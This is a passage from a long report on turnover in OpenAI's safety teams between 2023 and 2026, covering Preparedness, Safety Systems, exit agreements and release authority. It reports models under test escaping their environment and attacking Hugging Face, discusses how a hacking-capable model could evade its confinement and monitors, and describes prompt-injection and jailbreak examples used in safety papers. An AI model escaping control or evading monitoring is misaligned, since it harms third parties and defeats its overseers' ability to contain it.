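On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job. Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic, a main rival of OpenAI. Tang (2026) reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that the duties included making sure OpenAI developed and released AI safely and prepared for its risks. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said the company would soon be working with "extremely powerful models".

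By then the risks were less hypothetical than under Candela. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model High for cybersecurity risk. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and added, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. Fortune also noted that the framework was no longer purely voluntary, because the EU's AI Act had required leading AI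 companies to adopt such a policy since August 2025.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in the same month, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among existing teams. *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Calcalist's summary of that report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" and that more advanced technology called for more robust safeguards. A source told the newspaper of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

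OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the Financial Times' claim, apologized and corrected its article on 18 August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW published the denial above its original story and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

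In both accounts, the preparedness work continues, senior people are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and no dedicated head coordinates them. Neither account suggests that OpenAI dismissed the people who did the testing. Scandinaro remains at OpenAI and, according to TNW, now studies the implications of AI that can repeatedly improve itself.

The disagreement is over whether those people still form a team. The Financial Times has them belonging to other groups, with Preparedness no longer existing as a unit, while OpenAI's account is that the unit has lost a layer of management. OpenAI has not published an organization chart showing who the testers report to and whether they still plan their work together, which would largely settle the question. Until it does, "disbanded" is too strong to state as fact, and "nothing but a change of leader" is hard to accept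 without question because it relies on the company's own description.

### One owner or several

The best argument for consolidation is that the original Preparedness team could discover that a model was dangerous but depended on other teams to make it safer. Other teams can ignore a central group's written warnings. If the biology specialists work directly with the people training the model, they may notice a problem months earlier and help fix it before it delays a launch. In the second framework, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for stronger models would need planning and coordination across the company, beyond what it takes to measure a model's abilities. The division into the three subjects in its August statement is not arbitrary, since they match the three categories in that framework, and a virologist and a hacking expert have little reason to share a test laboratory.

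The argument for a dedicated owner is that some of the worst risks span several subjects. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories would probably interact, and the second framework describes a serious case. A model that is good at hacking and can pursue a long task without direction might get around the controls that confine and monitor it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Somebody has to combine the findings from different tests, because a cybersecurity lead might conclude that the test environment safely contains the model's hacking skills, while a colleague studying autonomy might conclude that the model is persistent but no great threat online. The Hugging Face attack, in which models under test escaped and attacked another company's systems, was much closer to this combined danger than to anything a single test would measure.

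In the new arrangement that person is presumably Jain. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and so has to divide attention between catastrophic risk and everyday problems such as harmful answers and faulty filters. A head of Preparedness had only catastrophic risk to worry about, and could say that a model was not ready without being in charge of the safeguards meant to make it ready.

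OpenAI's decision in early August to slow work on a model with critical hacking abilities is evidence that its process can still produce a warning without a separate head of Preparedness. But this is only one case, and a slowdown may be less than the framework requires, which is a halt until suitable safeguards have been specified.

On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to bring the testers closer to the engineers, but it could have done so while keeping a Head of Preparedness. A May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, still lists that post among those who can propose changes to the framework, separately from the Head of Safety Systems. Several others on the list can also propose changes, so OpenAI can still update its rules without the post, but losing it removes the only person on the list whose main concern was catastrophic risk from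 the models themselves.

The repeated changes may have done more damage than any single structure would have. In about two years, OpenAI went from a dedicated head to shared leadership, to several teams with no named head, back to a dedicated head, and then to separate subject leads under Jain. Much of the job is forecasting, because security and safeguards take time to build. In another example in the 2023 framework, the team predicts that a model will reach critical hacking ability within six months. Scandinaro was not head for quite long enough to make such a forecast in the first week and still be in the job when it came due.

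## Safety Systems: Lilian Weng's team, her exit and her successors

Safety Systems built many of the safeguards that Preparedness relied on. It is the only one of the three teams not known to have gone long without a head. Both of Lilian Weng's successors already worked on safety at OpenAI when they took over.

### How the team began

Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on robotics. Her first project there, a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, took two years, according to AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. In 2021, as the company turned to language models, she built an applied research team. One of its products was a free tool that let outside developers check text for hate, violence and other harmful content.

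The methods behind that tool later became part of Safety Systems' work. Todor Markov, Weng and six others explained them in the August 2022 paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Harmful messages are a tiny share of real traffic, so a random sample contains mostly harmless ones, from which a classifier learns little. The team therefore used active learning. The existing classifier selected messages that it scored as probably harmful or could not classify with confidence, people labelled them, and the team trained the next version on the results.

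After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked Weng to rethink its safety work on released models and combine it under one team. The exact date is not public, but she was running the team by mid-August, so it formed in roughly the same months that Willner decided to leave.

By November 2024, Weng's team had more than 80 people, including researchers, engineers and policy experts. Willner's team reportedly had about a dozen when ChatGPT became popular. Comparing the two overstates the growth, because Weng's team also took in people who had been doing safety research elsewhere in the company, while Willner's had mostly written and enforced rules.

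### What the team owned

The fullest public account of the team's work is Weng's farewell note, which naturally focuses on the team's successes. She listed policies for how models should behave, training models when to refuse, resistance to jailbreaks, safety tests and system cards, moderation models, and the engineering that connected this work to live products.

Deciding when a model should refuse is hard because it can make mistakes in both directions, such as helping a fraudster or refusing a harmless question about sharks. In an April 2024 job advertisement for the team's Model Safety Research group, OpenAI listed among its main problems how to enforce "nuanced safety policies" without making the model less helpful or capable.

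One of the team's answers was to score a model's replies against written rules during training. Weng, her eventual successor Johannes Heidecke and eight others described the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, which OpenAI published in July 2024. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each reply a score. The new method adds a second score:

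total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is another language model's estimate of the probability that the reply has a certain feature, such as an apology or a moral lecture. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts for or against the reply.

Suppose a user asks for a fake email from a bank, and the model being trained produces three replies. In this invented example, the preference score is 2 for a well-written fake email and 0.5 for each of two refusals, one polite and one preachy. The rules add 1 point for refusing, subtract 1 for lecturing the user and subtract 3 for writing the banned text. The totals are −1 for the fake email, 0.5 for the preachy refusal and 1.5 for the polite refusal, so training pushes the model towards the polite refusal.

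When the policy changes, staff can rewrite the rules and adjust a few weights instead of paying people to rate thousands of new replies. Willner had found the same advantage in using GPT-4 as a moderator. But the language model that grades the replies can make mistakes, and training will then teach those mistakes to the new model. The method also works better for judging refusals, which have features that are easy to list, than for judging something like the quality of an essay.

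Jailbreaks needed a different approach, because many of them work by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a model that treats all text alike may obey. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an April 2024 paper, Eric Wallace, Weng, Heidecke and three others trained models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from web pages or documents. An assistant that reads a user's mail should therefore summarize a message containing the words "forward everything in this inbox to me" rather than obey it. The ranking helps only when instructions conflict, so it doesn't stop a user from asking for something harmful in a way that the developer didn't think to forbid.

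In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its free moderation tool with a version built on GPT-4o that could check images as well as text.

The engineering gets the least attention in press coverage, but the other work depends on it. Staff need logs to find out what went wrong and a way to run classifiers on a reply before the user sees it. Weng also mentioned a new system for rapid response. Retraining a large model takes time, so a filter is probably the only defence available in the first few days after a new jailbreak starts spreading.

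Most of this structure remained after Weng left. OpenAI's 2026 job listing *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes a group within Safety Systems that builds tools for measuring risk and enforcing safeguards. OpenAI says another group, Safety Oversight Research, develops ways to identify misuse of the models and misalignment, which is model behaviour that the developers did not intend.

### Illustration: a request for a fraudulent email

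The invented example of the fake bank email also shows how responsibility moved between teams, although the public record does not establish who handled every part of such a case.

A user might ask ChatGPT to write an email telling a bank's customers that their accounts are locked and that they must confirm their passwords through a link. The usage rules forbid fraud, so the model clearly shouldn't write it for a scammer. But a company might ask for the same email to train its staff to spot such messages, and somebody has to decide whether the model should write it, write a version clearly marked as a sample, or only describe the warning signs.

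Training then turns this decision into behaviour, as in the scoring example. If the user words the request so that the model doesn't refuse, a filter may still catch the reply. In early 2023 OpenAI's public moderation tool would probably have missed a fake bank email, because the tool looked for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a convincing email need not contain any of these. The September 2024 version added a category for illicit behaviour, but it covers advice and instructions for wrongdoing, so a finished email might still have passed. OpenAI may have had other filters that it did not make public.

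One such email proves little about the person asking. If the same account requests forty versions in six languages, monitoring should pick up the pattern, and OpenAI can warn the user or close the account.

| Step | Early 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Trust and safety, under Willner | Safety Systems for the model's behaviour; owner of the usage rules unknown |
| Training | Researchers working on GPT-4; no single safety team known | Safety Systems, with the researchers who trained the model |
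| Filter | Markov, Weng and colleagues built the public tool; owner of the filters on ChatGPT unclear | Safety Systems |
| Monitoring | Trust and safety | Safety Systems for the automated tools; threat intelligence staff for investigations |
| Account action | Trust and safety | Unknown, probably investigators and operations staff |

In early 2023, the people who wrote OpenAI's rules also dealt with the accounts that broke them, but they relied on researchers elsewhere to train the model. By late 2024, one team handled both the training and the filters, so it could fix a weak refusal and add a filter as a backup without asking another department. The investigators who saw what fraudsters were doing seem to have worked outside that team by then, which probably made it harder for the two groups to coordinate.

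### Weng's promotion and exit

OpenAI promoted Weng to vice president of research and safety in August 2024. On 8 November, she announced that her last day would be 15 November.

Weng published her note to colleagues on X. She called the decision to leave extremely hard and reviewed her work on robots, applied research and Safety Systems, which she called both stressful and exciting. After nearly seven years, she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She also had "extremely high confidence that the team will continue thriving", as quoted by AI News. She did not criticize OpenAI or express disagreement over safety in the note, and she did not disclose her next job.

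OpenAI thanked Weng for "breakthrough safety research and building rigorous technical safeguards" and said it was confident Safety Systems would keep playing a key role for the hundreds of millions of people who used its products. It was still working on a transition plan when the news came out, which suggests that it had not finished dividing up her duties.

When Weng left, OpenAI was already replacing much of its research leadership. John Schulman, a co-founder who wrote the paper on rule-based rewards with nine others, had left in August. Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph had also recently left.

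According to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*, Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and Weng, Schulman and Zoph were among those who joined her. Zeff wrote in Wired in 2026 that Weng left OpenAI to co-found the company. That may be true, but about three months passed between her exit and the founding, and her note did not mention a new company.

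Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines at the end of July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She wanted more predictable work with clearer limits. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back.

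Weng returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She knows how OpenAI's safeguards came about, but she no longer runs them. OpenAI had already put someone else in charge of Safety Systems by the time she returned.

### The handover to Heidecke

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. Zeff says Heidecke became head of Safety Systems in 2024, after Weng left, which would put the handover in the last six weeks of the year. But when Weng announced her exit, TechCrunch wrote that she had been a vice president since August and head of Safety Systems before that, which suggests an August handover. TNW says Heidecke left in July 2026 "after two years" in the post, which also fits August 2024 better than December.

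He seems somewhat more likely to have taken over in August than after mid-November, though OpenAI's remark about a transition plan shows that someone still had to take over at least some of Weng's duties in November. An August start would have given him about three months in charge while Weng was still at the company, probably above him. If he started after mid-November, they overlapped for at most a week after her announcement.

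Either way, he already knew the team's work, including why it trained refusals as it did. He had co-written the papers on rule-based rewards and the instruction hierarchy with Weng, and TNW lists rule-based rewards, model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities among his responsibilities.

*Deliberative Alignment*, a paper OpenAI published on 20 December 2024, five weeks after Weng's last day, is a further test of continuity. It describes how the company trained its o1 models, which reason through a problem in writing before they answer. With earlier methods, a model had to infer the underlying policy from examples of good and bad replies. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the text of the policy and trains it to apply that text.

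The researchers began with a model they had trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe. They gave it a range of requests with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and asked it to reason about the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, judged the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy from these examples and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn to recall the policy without seeing it. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scored new answers. The judge did not see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that merely looks good could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

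In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to take payments for an adult website without the police being able to trace them. The user writes the request in a simple code, which an ordinary filter might not have deciphered, and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. The model decodes the text, identifies the attempted trick in its reasoning, goes through the policy on helping with crimes, and refuses.

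The method has an obvious drawback, because the model must spend time reasoning, and it can apply a policy only as well as OpenAI has written it. The method also made the policy writers more important, because OpenAI now used their text to train the model as well as to guide staff.

The paper's fifteen authors include Heidecke but not Weng. They also include Saachi Jain, who succeeded Heidecke in 2026; Andrea Vallone, who led the model policy team; and Mia Glaese, who now oversees research and safety and signs papers as Amelia Glaese. Three other authors, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, moved to Meta in 2025, though they were better known for work on reasoning than on safety.

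This is good evidence that the team kept its technical knowledge through the change of leader. It is weaker evidence that Heidecke's team could start something equally ambitious, because o1-preview had come out in September and most of the research must have happened while Weng was still at OpenAI. Authorship is also no evidence of influence, since Heidecke could know every detail of the method and still have had less influence than Weng in discussions about launches.

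### Andrea Vallone and the model policy team

The next important departure was that of Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, the team within Safety Systems that worked out what the model should do in difficult cases. Wired reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. OpenAI confirmed this and said it was looking for a replacement. Her team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime.

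Vallone had spent much of the previous year working on how ChatGPT should respond to people who showed signs of mental distress or were becoming emotionally dependent on it. The usual tools, filters and refusals, are poorly suited to these cases. A person who talks to a chatbot every night for three months may never ask for anything forbidden, so a filter may have nothing to catch. A refusal can also do harm, since someone thinking about suicide who gets only a stock apology may be left worse off.

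In October 2025, OpenAI published the results of this work, for which it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that about 0.15% of its some 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Vallone announced her exit within about a month of this report, when OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' deaths.

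She joined Anthropic, a competitor, in January 2026 and worked on its alignment team under Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment. She was hard to replace because she had studied how a model should respond to a distressed person and also knew how to train one to do so, having co-written the papers on rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment.

Her team still existed in 2026. According to techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Kolter's list of the company's safety groups that year included a model policy team that develops the Model Spec, the written specification of model behaviour. He listed it separately from Safety Systems, so it may have changed departments after she left, or he may have been listing the groups by subject.

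### The July 2026 reorganization

Heidecke told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Glaese, who until then had been vice president of research and head of alignment. Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and leaving less time between releases, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Zeff, who reported the memo, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that same week and had said that the model showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models.

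The coordination problem was probably real. In a 2026 advertisement for a safety program manager, OpenAI said that Safety Systems needed someone to "streamline our safety review process" and to combine the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. When releases are several weeks apart instead of several months, a disagreement between two of those groups can use up most of the testing time. Having safety staff report to research could improve coordination and still reduce their influence.

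Weng held the title of vice president of research and safety from August to November 2024, before Glaese did, although TNW called Glaese's position "a newly created role" and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also presented it as new. If Heidecke took over Safety Systems that August, OpenAI had also already placed a vice president of research and safety above the head of that team. No one is publicly known to have held the title in the twenty months between Weng and Glaese. OpenAI may have given Glaese wider powers than Weng had, but it has not described either job publicly in enough detail to compare them.

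Glaese was a reasonable choice on technical grounds. Before joining OpenAI, Glaese was first author of the 2022 paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned from human judgments about whether it had broken specific written rules. Weng's team later used a related approach. Jain also knew the methods the two were now responsible for, having been a doctoral student of Mądry's at MIT and then worked on safety training at OpenAI.

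Jain's job soon grew to include the Preparedness subject leads. Weng had also handled both Safety Systems and Preparedness for a few months in 2024, but she shared Preparedness with Candela, and the models were much less capable then.

OpenAI was also losing long-serving staff below the top posts. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, announced his exit in the same week as Heidecke, after nine years of safety research. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams and had worked with Weng on the 2022 moderation paper, also left in July. At least five of the ten people who wrote the paper on rule-based rewards had left OpenAI within about two years of its publication: Schulman, Weng, Vallone, Heidecke and Achiam. Of these five, only Weng is known to have returned.

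The departures continued into the autumn. David Robinson, who had earlier led the safety team's work on transparency, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and called for safeguards comparable to those for nuclear technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

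## How far the stated reasons explain the exits

None of the three leaders is on record as leaving in protest. Willner gave family reasons, and Weng wrote that she wanted to explore something new. OpenAI moved Mądry to a different job, and the account of that move comes from the company rather than from him. Many of the other explanations are inferences that reporters and former colleagues drew from the timing of the exits and from what else was happening at OpenAI.

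### What the three did and said afterwards

Willner's explanation is the most detailed, and he probably did not invent his plans for a summer with his children. When he spoke at Harvard in March 2024, eight months after stepping down, he directed his complaint about neglected harms at regulators.

Weng's return to OpenAI in 2026 is better evidence than her farewell note of why she left. People who leave a company in disgust rarely return, although she might have objected to something in 2024 that had changed by 2026.

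Mądry's own view of his move is the hardest to find. ThePrint's headline was *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, while The Information's was *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Both are accurate. Mądry later left OpenAI for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to a short AIChief item based on The Verge's reporting. The venture was a move away from safety work, but he left too long after July 2024 for this to tell us much about what he wanted then.

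### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who criticized the company could have had a lot to lose. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn, or "vest", over time. Business Insider noted that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Once it has vested, it normally belongs to the employee.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release of legal claims against the company. The release included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. Kelsey Piper reported in a follow-up article for Vox that, according to the exit paperwork, employees had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested equity, and that some had only seven days to accept the documents. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break the promise, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI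 Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Piper broke the story on 17 May 2024. Altman apologized the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May, Piper published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the staff's equity, and these contained the provisions for taking it back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had signed similar documents. Altman may have signed the papers without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the provisions.

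OpenAI dropped the terms on 23 May. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. Anyone whose agreement also barred OpenAI from criticizing them was therefore still bound by it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released, but gave no figure.

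| Person | Main work | Left or moved | Standard clause still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave Willner | Trust and safety | July 2023 | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance research | April 2024 | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superalignment | May 2024 | Yes, for about another week |
| Aleksander Mądry | Preparedness | July 2024 (moved) | No |
| John Schulman | Training and alignment research | August 2024 | No |
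| Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph | Technology and research management | September 2024 | No |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | October 2024 | No |
| Lilian Weng | Safety Systems | November 2024 | No |

Of the three safety leaders, only Willner left while the clause was in use. Altman had signed the incorporation papers three months before Willner left, so the threat to equity already existed. No public evidence shows that Willner signed an agreement or that OpenAI asked him to. If he did sign, the agreement probably still bound him when he gave his Harvard talk, and he could not have told the audience about it.

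Some people spoke out despite the clause. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, and Leike publicly criticized OpenAI six days before the company backed down. But both were willing to risk a lot to speak, and others who disagreed may not have been.

### Why a polite farewell proves little

Sutskever left in May 2024 with a statement that praised Altman, Brockman and Murati. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI (Fortune, 2024). The statement did not mention any concerns about Altman, whom he had helped remove as chief executive six months earlier. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been worried about Altman for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

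Murati's case is similar. In recorded testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, more than a year and a half after she left, she said Altman had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against one another. She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Even a public show of support can mislead. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. According to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms, she told the jury she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

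Some invented numbers show how the exit agreements weaken friendly farewells as evidence that a leaver was contented. Suppose that 95 out of 100 contented leavers write a friendly farewell, and that 80 out of 100 unhappy ones do too because they could otherwise lose their equity. A reader who starts with a 50% estimate that a leaver is contented should raise it to only 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%, after a friendly farewell. Without that threat, if only 40 of the 100 unhappy leavers wrote one, the estimate should rise to 95/(95 + 40), or about 70%.

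Weng's friendly note, written after OpenAI had dropped the clause, should therefore count for more than the same note would have in 2023, but it still isn't strong evidence. She was staying in a small industry where former colleagues become investors, employers and co-founders, and she had built the team she was leaving. Confidentiality rules also stayed in force after the clause was dropped. When current and former employees published an open letter about AI risks in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin and suggested that other agreements were stopping the signatories from saying more.

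Open protest did become easier for some employees. In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, wrote on social media that she had resigned on "principle" over OpenAI's partnership with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

People who stay, as Mądry did in 2024, have a job to protect as well as a reputation. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three said they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had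 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### The people who did give safety reasons

Leike's resignation was the clearest protest of the period. He wrote on 17 May 2024 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the statement that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The following week, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced that she had also quit, and that she shared Leike's concerns and had others of her own.

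Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the exits were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He thought many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

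The figure is one former employee's count and depends on whom he included. Goldman named Schulman as one of the leavers, but Schulman had given a milder reason for going. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, Schulman wrote that he was joining Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident his old teams would "continue to thrive without me". He did not say that OpenAI was a poor place to do alignment work, though his wish to do more of it might imply that.

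Brundage's announcement in October 2024 was gentler than Leike's. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too tight. He had shown Altman a draft, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he had not decided whether to accept, because it might compromise his independence.

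Meyer suggested that Brundage may also have had a career motive. OpenAI had been hiring senior policy staff above or alongside him, and he had just lost his economics group to the company's new chief economist. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered". Brundage did not mention it, and did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions. In other cases, outsiders have looked for hidden safety motives when people gave personal reasons for leaving. Either kind of guess could be right, but a direct statement is stronger evidence.

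Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved Brundage's team. She told the jury that the company had offered her the chance to find another job there, but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. She said about half the team left. She testified for Musk, who was suing the company, but her description of the choice she faced is similar to what Brundage had written about the team's staff moving elsewhere.

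Most of these people worked on future systems, so their complaints apply only partly to the three posts. If OpenAI denied Superalignment the computing power it had promised, research on controlling superhuman AI would suffer, but filters that block fraudulent emails would work as well as before. Kokotajlo's main complaints to Goldman were about power inside the company and a "chilling effect" on publishing research into AGI risks. Goldman also noted that OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models.

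Some of the criticism does apply to released products. Leike's phrase "safety culture and processes" is broad enough to include the tests before a launch, though he did not name one that OpenAI had skipped. Brundage complained that AI companies cut corners in dealing with biased and made-up answers, which are common faults in public chatbots, but he was writing about the whole industry. In June 2024, Kokotajlo named a specific release, saying some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and the launch was not OpenAI's.

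The two kinds of work also shared people and methods. Schulman had helped to write the paper on rule-based rewards, and Todor Markov, who was also on Goldman's list, had built moderation tools for ChatGPT while Willner ran trust and safety. In April 2025, Markov gave a declaration supporting a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's case. Fortune (2025) reported that he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. The judge declined to accept the brief, finding that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions, so the court did not test what Markov said. His complaint was about Altman's honesty rather than the safety of ChatGPT, but he had done the same sort of work as Willner and Weng.

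### Ordinary turnover

Many senior people left OpenAI in 2024, including several who did not run safety work. Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product, left around the same time as Schulman. Brockman took a sabbatical that August. After Schulman left, only three of the company's eleven founders remained, by TechCrunch's count.

The pattern continued in 2026, when OpenAI lost the head of its Sora video app, the vice president of its science programme and the technology chief of its business products in a single month, according to Fortune (2026). Zoph returned from Thinking Machines in early 2026 and left again five months later, when he was running enterprise sales. Kahn and Goldman (2026) described a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent" in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Experienced people had attractive offers whether or not they were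 unhappy, and a former head of safety at OpenAI would have been valuable to a competitor.

This makes the changes in the three posts look less remarkable. If every senior leader at OpenAI had a 50% chance of leaving or changing jobs within sixteen months, all three posts would change hands about one time in eight by luck alone. The real odds are unknown, and the moves were not independent, since Weng's promotion and Mądry's reassignment were both part of the mid-2024 reshuffle.

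However, turnover elsewhere in the company is an imperfect comparison. Meyer thought many of the 2024 resignations were explicitly or probably connected with OpenAI's changing attitude to safety, and included Murati's because she had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side. If Meyer is right, the same conflict may have pushed out people on both sides, and a high exit rate among product executives would not prove that the safety exits were routine.

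A proper test would follow everyone employed at OpenAI on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2024, for a year. It would compare people who worked on the safety of released models with AGI safety researchers and with other staff of similar seniority and length of service. It would also have to count internal moves separately, because Mądry lost his post without leaving the company. The same figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind would help show whether OpenAI was unusual.

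Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest is Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of 30 people left, but it covers only one group. That number would stand out if 30% of comparable researchers left in the same months, since a group of 30 would then have lost about nine, but not if half of them left. OpenAI could settle this with its personnel records, and an outsider could make a rough comparison using LinkedIn profiles and the author lists of OpenAI's papers.

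## Who could delay or stop a release

The effect of the departures on released models depends partly on what the people who left had the power to stop. None of the three posts is known to have included a veto. Since December 2023, OpenAI's published rules have let the chief executive, or someone he designates, decide whether to launch a model, and have let the board overrule that decision. The people who test the models and advise the chief executive have changed several times, as has the directors' ability to get information independently.

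| From | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI researchers and outside red teamers | Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft | OpenAI's leadership; in practice Microsoft for its own products | OpenAI's board |
| December 2023 | Preparedness | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | OpenAI's board |
| September 2024 | Preparedness | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC and the full board |
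| April 2025 | Several teams | SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal | Chief executive or delegate | SSC and the full board |
| October 2025 | Several teams | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC, even if a model passes the framework's tests |
| July 2026 | Specialists under Saachi Jain, within research | SAG, chair not public | Chief executive or delegate | SSC, as before |

### The Deployment Safety Board

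OpenAI and Microsoft jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Its rules are not public, so the best evidence of its powers comes from cases in which people allegedly ignored it or misreported its decisions.

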